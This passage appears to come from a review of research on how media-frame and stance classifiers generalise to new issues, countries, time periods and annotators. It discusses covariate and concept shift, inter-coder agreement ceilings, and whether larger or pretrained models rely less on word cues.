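The change of setting lowered scores far more than the change of issue did. RoBERTa, trained on US news about same-sex marriage, scored 72.5 percent on that kind of news but 43 percent on speeches about the same subject. Removing that subject from its training data lowered the score by only another 2 points.

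The country, period, medium and frame proportions all changed at once in this test. The speeches came from debates between 2004 and 2017 on bills about same-sex marriage. Fairness and equality was the main frame of only 4.5 percent of the US articles but 24 of the 100 speeches, while Legality fell from 27 percent of the articles to 9 percent of the speeches. The encoders also processed at most 256 tokens, about the average length of the articles. A parliamentary speech on a bill is usually many times longer, so the input probably included little more than the opening formalities.

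The concept may have changed too. A single honours student in political science labelled the speeches, so we don't know how often another coder would have agreed. The codebook's rules also fit speeches poorly. For example, a politician's name is a cue for the Political frame in a newspaper, but members of parliament refer to each other all the time. A single accuracy score for the whole move can't show how much of the 29.5-point drop came from each kind of shift.

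Khanehzar and colleagues describe the transfer to speeches as convincing, which overstates the evidence. With 100 speeches, the margin of error is roughly 10 points. A score of 47 probably beats always answering "Political", which scores 35, but a score of 40 may not. The paper also describes every method as above this baseline, but the three simpler ones scored between 32 and 34 when trained on other issues.

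### Breaking the link between topic and frame

In ordinary news, certain frames tend to occur with certain topics, so a method that detects only topics can appear to detect frames. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), which used a language model to describe the framing of a large news collection, found that the most common frames mostly occurred across several topics, but a few, such as concern for public safety, were concentrated in one.

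Chan, Freudenthaler and Müller (2024), in *Developing a synthetic news corpus to validate generic frame detection methods*, removed the link between topic and frame by commissioning articles. They randomly paired five topics (Ukraine, the coronavirus, technology companies, climate, and a free choice) with five frames (conflict, human interest, morality, responsibility and economic consequences). Four master's students in political science wrote and edited 100 articles to fit the pairs. This corpus is an extreme shift for a method that has learned to predict the frame from the topic, because the topic is now almost useless for that prediction.

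Most of the methods Chan and colleagues tested were unsupervised. These methods group articles by shared words, without labels, and a researcher then decides which frame each group corresponds to. To score every method as favorably as possible, Chan and colleagues tried all 120 ways of matching five groups to five frames and kept the one that best fit the true answers. Guessing would get about 20 percent right. Sorting the articles perfectly by topic would get 30 percent, because some pairs of topic and frame were more common by chance in the sample of 100 articles.

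Human coders using the standard questionnaire beat both figures under almost every way of combining their answers, but their best result was only about 50 percent. Three unsupervised methods (k-means clustering, principal component analysis and structural topic models) did clearly worse than the coders. Two others, plain topic models and a version that links topics into networks, came closer with some settings, as did two methods that start from keywords chosen by experts. The study was too small to show whether the keywords helped.

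The most surprising result is that two experts with doctorates in communication did no better than trained students, and were sometimes confident when they were wrong. On average they recognised the economic frame 73 percent of the time and the morality frame 36 percent. Chan and colleagues ask whether anyone should trust supervised classifiers that agree with human labels about 60 percent of the time if the humans recover the writer's intended frame only half the time. Coders may also rely on the topic when they read ordinary news, in which case a classifier that does the same will agree with them.

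That is speculation, since the study didn't test supervised classifiers. The students may also have failed to convey the frames they were given. After learning the intended answers, the experts tended to disagree with the ones for the morality articles, and they found elements of several frames in the same article.

### Errors that a new mix of texts would multiply

Covariate shift can lower a classifier's accuracy because classifiers do better on some kinds of text than on others. Accuracy falls if the new domain has more of the difficult kinds. A classifier that made no mistakes on any text would not be affected.

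Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens (2021), in *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media*, looked closely at what one classifier got wrong. They trained RoBERTa on 3,600 tweets about immigration, labelled both with the general policy frames and with more specific ones that show immigrants as heroes, victims or threats. It reached an average F1 of 0.71 on the general frames and 0.55 on the specific ones. They then read a random sample of 200 tweets with at least one mistake and described the common types:

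- The prediction was wrong according to the annotators, but a reader could defend it.
- The classifier guessed at an unstated meaning. It read "Stop immigration" as a claim that immigrants threaten public order.
- It lacked knowledge of the world. It missed the Political frame in a tweet addressed to Eric Trump.
- It relied on words that usually accompany a frame. A tweet that counted shootings, murders and assaults against migrants in Italy should have been coded as showing immigrants as victims, and the classifier missed this.
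- It could not tell whether "you" meant a particular person or people in general.

Mendelsohn and colleagues don't say how common each type was. The mistake about violence is the clearest case of a word cue failing, because reports of crimes by immigrants and reports of crimes against them use much the same words and differ in who did what to whom.

There was no domain shift here, because the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets. But such a weakness would cause more errors in a new domain where the affected tweets were more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier is wrong on 80 percent of tweets about violence against immigrants and on 20 percent of all others. If tweets about such violence make up 5 percent of the collection, the classifier is wrong 23 percent of the time. In a collection from an organisation that monitors hate crime, they might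 make up half, and the error rate would be 50 percent, even with the same classifier, labels and coding rules.

A classifier's performance depends on who wrote the texts as well as on their subject. The classifiers for both general and specific frames did better on tweets by American conservatives than on those by liberals, although the training data included slightly fewer conservative tweets (334 against 385). Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that conservatives frame immigration in more uniform language.

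*MANTIS* (2026) comes closer to isolating covariate shift, though for fake news rather than frames. It changes how Chinese news items are presented and compares results on the changed and original versions. Four language models, prompted without examples, had an average macro F1 of 0.69 on the originals. This fell to 0.52 when the style changed, 0.51 when the emotional tone changed and 0.46 when the items took on features of how news spreads online. These models had no labelled training set to learn cues from, so a classifier can depend on presentation even without fine-tuning. If the rewriting also removed useful information, that may explain some of the drop.

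### Change over time

A classifier also meets a new domain if it simply stays in use. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, examined names in true and fake news on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Their examples include these:

| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 | Number of items, 2010–2017 | Number of items, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
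| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | 8 | 95 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | 21 | 43 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | 24 | 53 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |

A classifier trained on the earlier items would likely learn to treat Trump's name as a sign of true news, and that cue would be wrong for two-thirds of the 2018 items that mention him. The proportions of the labels hardly changed, with fake items making up 25 percent of the training data and about 20 percent of the later data. The concept didn't change either, since the year doesn't affect whether a story counts as false. The stories people told about Trump did change, so this is the case in which covariate shift looks like concept shift to a classifier that relies on names. Some of the figures rest on very little data, such as the eight items about Messi, which are too few to establish any pattern, and Zhu and colleagues chose these names as illustrations.

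Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which performance was about 10 percent lower when the test items were newer than the training items than when they were a random sample from the same period. Names seem to account for only part of such losses. To make their main model rely less on names, they trained a second model alongside it on the names alone, then discarded the second model. This raised BERT's macro F1 on the 2018 Weibo items from 0.760 to 0.771.

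Frame classifiers may lose accuracy over time more slowly than fake-news classifiers, because a retired politician's name mostly becomes rarer, while a familiar name in the fake-news data can become associated with the opposite label.

### Recent results on unseen issues and targets

Several recent studies of frame classifiers don't test them on a new issue. In *Clash of the models*, Jumle (2026) fine-tuned five encoders on web pages about two Swiss referendums, one on pensions and one on the environment. Their macro F1 scores were between 0.70 and 0.75. But both referendums were in the training data and the test data, so the scores don't show how well the encoders would do on a third referendum. The test set was also easier than the web pages themselves, because Jumle left out the 68 percent of paragraphs in which coders had found no frame, along with the 14 paragraphs about morality. Unless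 another classifier removed the unframed paragraphs first, these encoders would assign a frame to every one of them.

Other domain shifts change the language or the country. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained on the Media Frames Corpus. The model's accuracy fell from 67 percent on US news to 53 percent on Portuguese-language news. In *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a frame classifier used in a browser extension. The extension has more than 140,000 users, many of them journalists and fact-checkers, and displays the predicted frames under the heading "Topic". The classifier's macro F1 averages 0.60 over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data.

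Stance detection has more direct tests, because researchers routinely hold out the target, which is what a text is for or against. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on Arabic tweets. The training data covered vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. One test used tweets about women driving, a related target, and the other used tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year. For the second test, the organisers reserved the tweets on women's empowerment for validation. The main score averages F1 for "favour" and "against" and leaves out the third label, "none".

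| System | Women driving | Electric cars and school terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven fine-tuned encoders | 0.56–0.66 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Three prompted models, no examples | 0.67–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Winning entry | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Winning entry, counting "none" | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The winning entries, which relied on large language models, show that high accuracy on an unseen target is possible, but they had help that a user wouldn't have. The team that won the test on women driving used the public leaderboard to identify its system's errors and adjusted the output to correct them. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (2026) describes the fourth-placed system on the unrelated targets, which assumed known totals for each label, the information needed to correct for label shift. The winner on women driving was also much worse at recognising tweets that took no side, as the drop from 0.90 to 0.66 shows.

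Albalawi and colleagues were surprised that scores were higher on the unrelated targets. They suggest that tweets about the school year were easy because 70 percent were against it, often bluntly, while those about women driving were evenly split and full of sarcasm and conditional support. But six of the ten systems that the organisers ran themselves did better on women driving. The unexpected result therefore comes mostly from the competing teams' systems, and the targets differ in too many ways for the scores to show whether a related target helps.

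*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two other collections. On VAST, English texts in which only some of the test targets are new, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a macro F1 of 0.80, and GPT-5.6, prompted without examples, had 0.78. On ZS-CSD, Chinese conversations in which every test target is new, the fine-tuned model's score was 0.61 and GPT-5.6's was 0.74. The fine-tuned model's larger drop is consistent with fine-tuning having taught it cues tied to particular targets. But the collections also differ in language, and a reply in a conversation is harder to interpret than a single text, so a weaker model might have dropped further anyway.

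A developer who has no labels for a new target can still estimate performance on it by validating on a target left out of training. According to Albalawi and colleagues, one entrant, Razan Alsulieman, found that validation on tweets about the training targets greatly overestimated performance on the target "women driving". Holding out a whole training target gave a more reliable estimate for the unrelated targets. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* likewise recommends choosing between methods on data that shares no targets with the training set.

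## Whether a label means the same thing in a new domain

A classifier's score measures how often it matches human coders, so the score can fall in a new domain because the coders there apply the labels differently, which is called concept shift. To tell concept shift from a failure of the classifier, researchers have to study how people use the labels, as Daffara and colleagues did when they had two people apply the categories of the Media Frames Corpus to Brazilian news.

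### American frames in Brazilian articles

They drew 300 short articles at random from the politics and economics sections of the news site G1. The annotators were master's students, one from Brazil and one from Portugal, and worked from a nine-page version of the codebook. They labelled 50 articles in each of the first two weekly rounds and 100 in each of the last two, and met after every round to discuss ambiguous cases. The measure of their agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

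α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the primary frame, alpha rose over the rounds, except for a dip in the third, and reached 0.78 after the final discussion.

Daffara and colleagues contrast this with the American corpus, where alpha never exceeded 0.70. But the American alpha was calculated before the coders had discussed their disagreements. A small experiment by Card and colleagues offers a closer comparison. Two pairs of coders separately settled the disagreements in the same batches of 100 immigration articles, and alpha between the pairs also averaged 0.78. That figure overstates agreement, because articles on which the original pair had agreed from the start counted as agreement between the pairs. Still, there is little reason to think that the frames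 are easier to apply in Brazil.

Annotators in the Brazilian project hardly used seven of the fifteen frames. Cultural identity was never the primary frame, and six others came up fewer than 20 times each: Morality, Public opinion, Quality of life, Health and safety, Capacity and resources, and Security and defense. The annotators labelled 13 percent of articles Other, about the same share as in the American corpus, so they could usually find a listed frame. But when an article covered an issue the codebook wasn't written for, they tended to choose a general frame such as Economic. Daffara and colleagues suspect that the rarely used frames are tied to particular American issues.

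The counts alone can't confirm this. Politics and economics pages would probably contain few health frames in any country, which is label shift. If the label was a fallback, though, an American coder might have given the same article a more specific one. Coders from both countries would have to label the same articles to distinguish the two explanations, and this study had no American coders.

The clearest case of concept shift is the category Other. The American coders set irrelevant articles aside before labelling, but the Brazilian project put them under Other, together with stories about private matters, such as President Lula's decision not to move house before his inauguration. The two annotators agreed most on this category, yet the models did worst on it. Daffara and colleagues think the fine-tuned models failed because Other is very rare in the American training data. The change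 in labelling is a likelier cause, because they also found that Other is about as common in that data as in the Brazilian data.

Some disagreements between the annotators came from articles that fit two frames. A story about 18 billion reais in welfare payments for young children could be Quality of life or Fairness and equality. Another disagreement was about a headline announcing an adjustment of "bolsas", which here meant scholarships. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to scholarships is a major issue in Brazil and chose Policy prescription. The Portuguese annotator associated the word with "bolsa de valores", the stock exchange, and chose Economic. This looks more like a mistake than a difference in cultural perspective, which is how Daffara and colleagues treat it, because the Portuguese annotator relied on a word cue in an unfamiliar domain, as a classifier might.

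### How the models scored

Daffara and colleagues tested several prompted models and two encoders fine-tuned on the American corpus. The table shows both encoders and the two best prompted models.

| Model | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Brazil | F1, US | F1, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Multilingual-E5 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
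| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Majority-class baseline | 0.21 | 0.23 | – | – |

(The text of the paper puts XLM-RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4o on American articles at 8 points of accuracy, but its table gives 21.)

The two accuracy columns are not strictly comparable, because each American article has one reference label, but an answer for a Brazilian article counted as correct if it matched either annotator's label. If the models were scored against the labels from after the discussions, an alpha of 0.78 implies that the annotators still disagreed on roughly a fifth of the articles. Accepting either label can raise a model's accuracy by at most half that share, or about 10 points, above the average of its scores against each annotator. GPT-4o's gain of 13 points could therefore be as small as 3, and XLM-RoBERTa's loss of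 14 could be as large as 24.

F1 avoids this problem, because Daffara and colleagues computed it against each annotator separately and averaged the scores. By F1, GPT-4o gained 4 points and XLM-RoBERTa lost 20. GPT-4o also only tied with Multilingual-E5 on the Brazilian articles. The fine-tuned models clearly lost more, but this is weak evidence that prompting works better than fine-tuning in a new country.

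GPT-4o's performance may have held up because its prompt contained the same nine-page guidelines that the Brazilian project's annotators used. The American coders had worked from a longer codebook that changed over time, and their labels reflect habits they developed in training. XLM-RoBERTa would have learned those habits along with the frames. Daffara and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

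### How often coders agree

Mendelsohn and colleagues estimate that alpha for the primary frame was about 0.6 in the American corpus. Given how common each of the fifteen frames was in that corpus, this means that two coders chose the same primary frame for roughly two-thirds of articles. XLM-RoBERTa, with an accuracy of 0.67, matched the reference labels about as often as one coder matched another.

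Card and colleagues found that agreement among coders was lowest for same-sex marriage. On immigration, agreement was significantly higher in the third stage of the project than in the first, even for the same articles. By the third stage, the guidelines had matured, the coders were getting detailed feedback, and only one of them had also worked on the first stage, so it is unclear which change raised agreement.

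Coders agreed much less about which words expressed a frame. A version of alpha for highlighted passages averaged between 0.08 and 0.23, depending on the issue and stage. Card and colleagues consider this measure too harsh because it penalises differences in where coders start or end a passage, which the codebook barely covered. Still, the highlights are a weak standard for judging whether a classifier used the right words.

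Coders in other framing projects have also struggled to agree. Mendelsohn and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.45 when coders marked every frame in a tweet, choosing from three lists. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), which labels sentences with eight frames about time, reports average agreement of 0.49 for English and 0.59 for German, after repeated discussion and revision of the guidelines. Many datasets are published without an agreement figure. According to Daffara and colleagues, a 2023 shared task applied the American frames to news in nine languages without reporting agreement or checking whether the frames suited the new material.

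### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that a label has two values, and that two coders each choose the right one 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

A classifier that never made a mistake would match each coder 85 percent of the time, which is more often than the coders agree with each other.

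More generally, if a classifier is right with probability q and a coder with probability c, and their errors are independent, the classifier's expected score is

score = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c)

| Coder is right | Two coders agree | Score of a perfect classifier | Score of a classifier that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

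Coders who know little about a country will presumably make more errors. If their accuracy is 75 percent instead of 85, the score of the classifier in the last column falls from 0.78 to 0.70, even though the classifier is no worse. Coders' errors also make differences between classifiers look smaller. A true gap of 10 points appears as 7 points in the second row and 5 in the third. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about people, that a test may fail to distinguish an expert from a non-expert when the labels are uncertain enough.

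A classifier can agree with human coders more than they agree with each other, so agreement between coders is not the upper limit that researchers often take it to be. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In the simplest version, a model trained on the labels of two noisy coders had an F1 of 0.67 against them, while they had 0.58 against each other. Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the coders were, how much their thresholds differed and how much information the model lacked. When the model's answers were not random, the coders scored higher than the model in only one of 27 settings, where they were very consistent, had identical thresholds and used information that the model didn't have. Frame classifiers often lack information too, since coders use knowledge of politics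 that isn't in the text. Agreement between coders still roughly predicted the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 in the simplest version.

The formula assumes that the classifier doesn't repeat the coders' mistakes. If it does, it can score above 85 percent, and that score will overstate its accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with human labels is a lower bound on true accuracy, but only if, on items the humans got wrong, the classifier is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. A cue that misleads both coders and classifier, such as an article's topic, could break this condition.

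Daffara and colleagues used a regression to predict GPT-4o's accuracy on each frame in the American corpus from how much the annotators in each country agreed on that frame. (The paper mentions three predictors but names only these two.) The regression explained 53 percent of the variance in accuracy, and only agreement in the American corpus was a significant predictor. They found this surprising because GPT-4o was not trained on that corpus, and concluded that some frames have vague definitions that make them hard for both people and models to label.

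That may be true, but the ceiling would produce the same pattern even if GPT-4o had no difficulty with the frames, because unreliable reference labels lower every classifier's score. The regression also has at most fifteen data points, one per frame. It uses accuracy on American articles, although Daffara and colleagues ran it to find out what limits performance on Brazilian ones.

### Broad frames and narrow ones

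A label can keep its definition and still cover different material in each domain. Roy and Goldwasser divided the codebook's frames into sub-frames for three issues. For immigration, the Economic sub-frames include the minimum wage, stagnant salaries and cheap labour. For gun control, they are buyback programmes and the gun business, and for abortion they concern health care, providers and funding. No Economic sub-frame appears under more than one issue. A classifier trained on immigration would learn the Economic label from articles about pay and taxes, then have to apply it to articles about gun shops.

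Broad frames also hide differences between speakers. Mendelsohn and colleagues ran their classifiers on 2.66 million tweets about immigration and estimated how American users' political leanings affected the frames they used. Liberals used the broad Cultural Identity frame only slightly more than conservatives did. But liberals were much more likely to use a narrower frame that presents immigrants as heroes who bring cultural diversity, and conservatives were much more likely to use one that presents them as threats to national cohesion. Conservatives used the Economic frame slightly more, but it hid a similar divide between presenting immigrants as good workers and as a threat to jobs. These results rest on predicted labels, and the classifier was less accurate for the narrow frames, but the split is too large to dismiss for that reason.

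A classifier that learned the Cultural identity frame mainly from liberal tweets would have seen mostly praise of diversity, and might miss the frame in a conservative newspaper. Narrower labels would make this mismatch visible, but they apply to less text. Of the labelled tweets, 84 percent had at least one general policy frame, while 51 percent had at least one immigration frame. Roy and Goldwasser's sub-frame phrases occurred in only 11 to 16 percent of paragraphs. Narrow frames also don't transfer to new issues. For example, "threat to jobs" has no obvious counterpart in the gun control debate.

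### Clearer rules or separate labels

One response to disagreement is to refine the codebook, but a codebook can leave out a lot. Tai and Li (2026) give an example in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. Coders who had trained together on a scheme for classifying statements about European summits reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The 0.78 in the Brazilian study also came from coders who had talked to each other over four rounds, and Daffara and colleagues acknowledge that this could have led the coders to overfit to each other.

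Tai and Li propose finding the gaps by having a language model label a sample using the written codebook. Researchers then read five to ten documents for each common type of error and decide whether the model, the codebook or the reference label is wrong. They rewrite a rule only if the same flawed clause explains most of the cases.

Tai and Li tried this on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the category to any body found with marks of violence. They added the missing condition and stated when to use the fallback category, Other. On 1,045 new reports, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score for Other rose from 0.43 to 0.54, while its average over all categories hardly changed. They left another weak category alone because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had different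 reference labels, and rewording the codebook could not fix that.

However, a revision of the summit codebook that improved Gemma's results made Llama's worse. Tai and Li also caution that a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better, not that the new rule is right, and they didn't test the revised codebooks on human coders. Neither codebook is about framing, but Daffara and colleagues recommend similar changes for frames, such as replacing American examples with local ones and sharpening the contrast between overlapping categories. Any such revision can itself cause concept shift, because it changes the correct label of some articles used to train older classifiers.

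The other response is to keep each annotator's labels separate. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticises the usual practice of treating variation as noise, which assumes that every text has one true label. There is good evidence that much variation is systematic. *P1SCO* (2026), a study of more than 28,000 labels for social media interactions, found that annotators' age, gender, politics, nationality and personality predicted their choices. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators. In the Media Frames Corpus, coders' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article, so some evidently needed less evidence than others to mark a frame.

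*Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026) suggests that annotators from different countries may disagree about frames because they perceive events differently. It bases this on how people in France and the United States discussed political violence online, not on two groups of annotators labelling the same texts.

A stable difference isn't necessarily valid, because an annotator can misread a rule every time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking annotators to label the same item again. If the answer changes, the first label was probably noise. If it stays the same, someone still has to judge whether the reading is defensible. Researchers in language processing rarely collect these repeat labels.

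Separate labels made little difference in the Brazilian study. For the models in the table, F1 scores against the two annotators differed by only 0.02 or 0.03. The study also had only one annotator from each country, and one person can't represent a national perspective. Separate labels are often unavailable for the American corpus because most articles in the first stage had a single coder.

Clearer rules are the better remedy when researchers can trace a disagreement to a particular clause, as in the assassination example. Keeping each annotator's labels is more useful for testing a classifier in a new domain, because researchers can then score it on only the articles where the annotators agree. If accuracy falls as much on those articles as on the rest, disagreement over the labels is unlikely to be the main reason. Articles that annotators agree on are probably easier than average, so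 researchers need to apply the same restriction in the original domain. Daffara and colleagues kept both annotators' labels, so this test is possible for the Brazilian articles.

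## Whether larger and pretrained models depend less on word cues

A word-count classifier, a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model such as GPT-4o differ in three ways that people often lump together as "complexity". The first is size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The immigration classifiers of Boydstun and colleagues had about 10,600 parameters each, while the base version of BERT has 110 million. The second is the amount of pretraining, and a word-count classifier has none. The third is whether a developer trains the model on labelled articles or only describes the task in a prompt. Each has a different effect on how much a classifier depends on word cues.

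### How a large model can memorise the exceptions

A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough parameters to fit every label in its training data. Such models usually do better on average, but *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that they can do much worse on examples where a cue is misleading. The paper groups examples by label and cue, and reports the highest error rate among these groups.

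In the earlier example of 1,000 articles, the word "wages" predicts the label correctly in two groups of 450 and incorrectly in two groups of 50. A classifier that relies only on the word gets every article in the two small groups wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues trained their models with a common remedy for this, weighting the examples so that every group counts equally. Each exception would then count nine times as much as an ordinary article, and a classifier that relied on "wages" would have a weighted error of 50 percent, no better than guessing. A small model therefore has to learn a better rule, but a large one can use the cue for the 900 ordinary articles and memorise the other 100. Its training error is then zero regardless of the weights. For linear models that can fit the training data perfectly, the final classifier is the same with or without the weights.

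The tests used two image tasks and a simulation. In one task the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, because few of the blond people in the photographs were men. In the other, the label was whether a bird was a land or water species and the cue was the background.

| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | Over 60% |
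| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% |

In all three cases the average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

A large model could also use the right feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. In their simulation of 3,000 examples, the cue is easy to read from the input and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The right feature is so noisy that the best rule based on it alone is correct only about 84 percent of the time. A model that uses the cue therefore has 300 examples to memorise, compared with about 475 for one that uses the right feature.

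Less memorising wins because it takes smaller weights, as in the geometric skew of Nagarajan and colleagues. For a linear model, Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds of this form on the squared size of the weights, where a, b and c are constants:

using the cue: size ≤ a + b × (number of exceptions)

using the right feature: size ≥ c × (number of all examples)

The first quantity is smaller if exceptions are rare enough. The proof requires that at most about one example in 2,000 be an exception, although the effect appeared in experiments where one in ten was.

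The harm disappeared when the cue fitted only half of the simulated examples, and when it was hard enough to read from the input. It also disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues removed ordinary examples until all four groups were the same size. On the hair colour task, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4 percent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and about the same average error as the small network trained on all the data.

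News frames meet one of these conditions, because a word in an article is much easier to detect than the frame of the whole article. They meet the other much less well, because exceptions to frame words are common. Using long word lists, Field and colleagues identified the right primary frame for only 57 percent of articles, so a model would need a lot of capacity to memorise all the exceptions.

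### Later results on size

Most developers of frame classifiers don't weight groups, because that requires knowing the cue in advance. Sagawa and colleagues had already noted that without these weights, models of every size do badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied unweighted training in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and trained each model both from scratch and after pretraining.

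Larger size seems to help mainly when models are pretrained. Pretrained models did better on the worst group as they grew, both on the bird images and on MNLI, where the misleading cue is a negation word in the second sentence. Models trained from scratch stayed about the same, and larger models never did clearly worse in either case.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the balance of the labels also matters. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, including five sizes of BERT. Larger models usually did better on the worst group if the classes were suitably balanced, with gains of up to 12 percentage points for models that fitted all their training labels and up to 40 points for those that did not. Without suitable balancing, larger models did no better or did worse. The harm was greatest on CivilComments,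 where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly eight to one.

The method of balancing also mattered. When LaBonte and colleagues showed the network toxic comments more often to make up for their rarity, accuracy on the worst group collapsed over a long training run. They think the network overfitted to the few examples it saw repeatedly, which fits the account of Sagawa and colleagues. Discarding some of the harmless comments before training worked better, but doing the same with frames would remove most of the articles. Crime and punishment is the primary frame of only 20 articles on same-sex marriage, so cutting every frame to the size of the rarest would leave at most 300 of the 4,356 articles.

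BERT never fitted all of MNLI's training labels in these experiments, and LaBonte and colleagues believe this is why larger models helped so much on MNLI. MNLI has 393,000 sentence pairs. A frame corpus with a few thousand articles per issue is much easier to memorise, so larger models may help less with framing than they did with MNLI.

Other studies of model size also report mixed results. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested language models on text classification with several types of cue, including style. For example, casual language accompanies high ratings in beer reviews, because professional reviewers write formally and give lower marks. BERT was vulnerable to every type of cue, and larger models were not reliably more robust. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a cue can improve performance on data from the same source as the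 training data. Choosing a model size by its score on held-out data from that source can therefore favour a model that relies more on the cue.

### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, make it possible to separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where word overlap is a misleading cue. They also trained the models to recognise paraphrases among questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, which includes pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" that share all their words but differ in meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

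| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | 110 million | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 340 million | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | As BERT base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | As BERT large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

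On HANS, tripling BERT's size added 9 points, and pretraining the base model on ten times as much text added nearly 12. Without pretraining, BERT did no better than chance. These gains did not carry over to PAWS, where every model was wrong more often than right and pretraining made the base version of BERT slightly worse.

Tu and colleagues attribute both results to the training examples that contradict the cue. In MNLI, 727 pairs, fewer than one in 500, have a second sentence that uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. To test whether such pairs mattered, they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap. When they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not hurt their performance.

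By this account, pretraining helps a model learn more from a few exceptions to a cue, but doesn't teach it to ignore the cue. A pretrained model that sees too few exceptions does as badly as one trained from scratch. The Quora data have only 247 exceptions of the PAWS kind, and those are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100 percent, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90 percent with nearly 12,000 examples. The HANS sentences come from a handful of templates, while those in PAWS are more than twice as long and structurally more complex.

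Exceptions to a frame cue are probably more like the examples in PAWS. To learn that an article full of the word "wages" can belong under Quality of life, a model has to connect passages throughout the article, and its training data may include only a few dozen such articles about any one issue.

The exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. During the later passes, the loss on MNLI's validation set rose while accuracy there held steady. Early stopping based on validation loss, which Daffara and colleagues used, could therefore end training before the model has learned the exceptions. But longer training also caused the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they repeated rare examples.

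### Whether out-of-domain accuracy follows in-domain accuracy

A model may score better in a new domain because it is better at the task everywhere, not because it depends less on word cues. On one view, accuracy in new domains largely follows accuracy in the training domain, so developers need only improve the latter.

The cross-issue test by Khanehzar and colleagues fits this view. The encoders scored higher than the simpler methods throughout, but both lost similar amounts of accuracy when the training data did not include the test issue.

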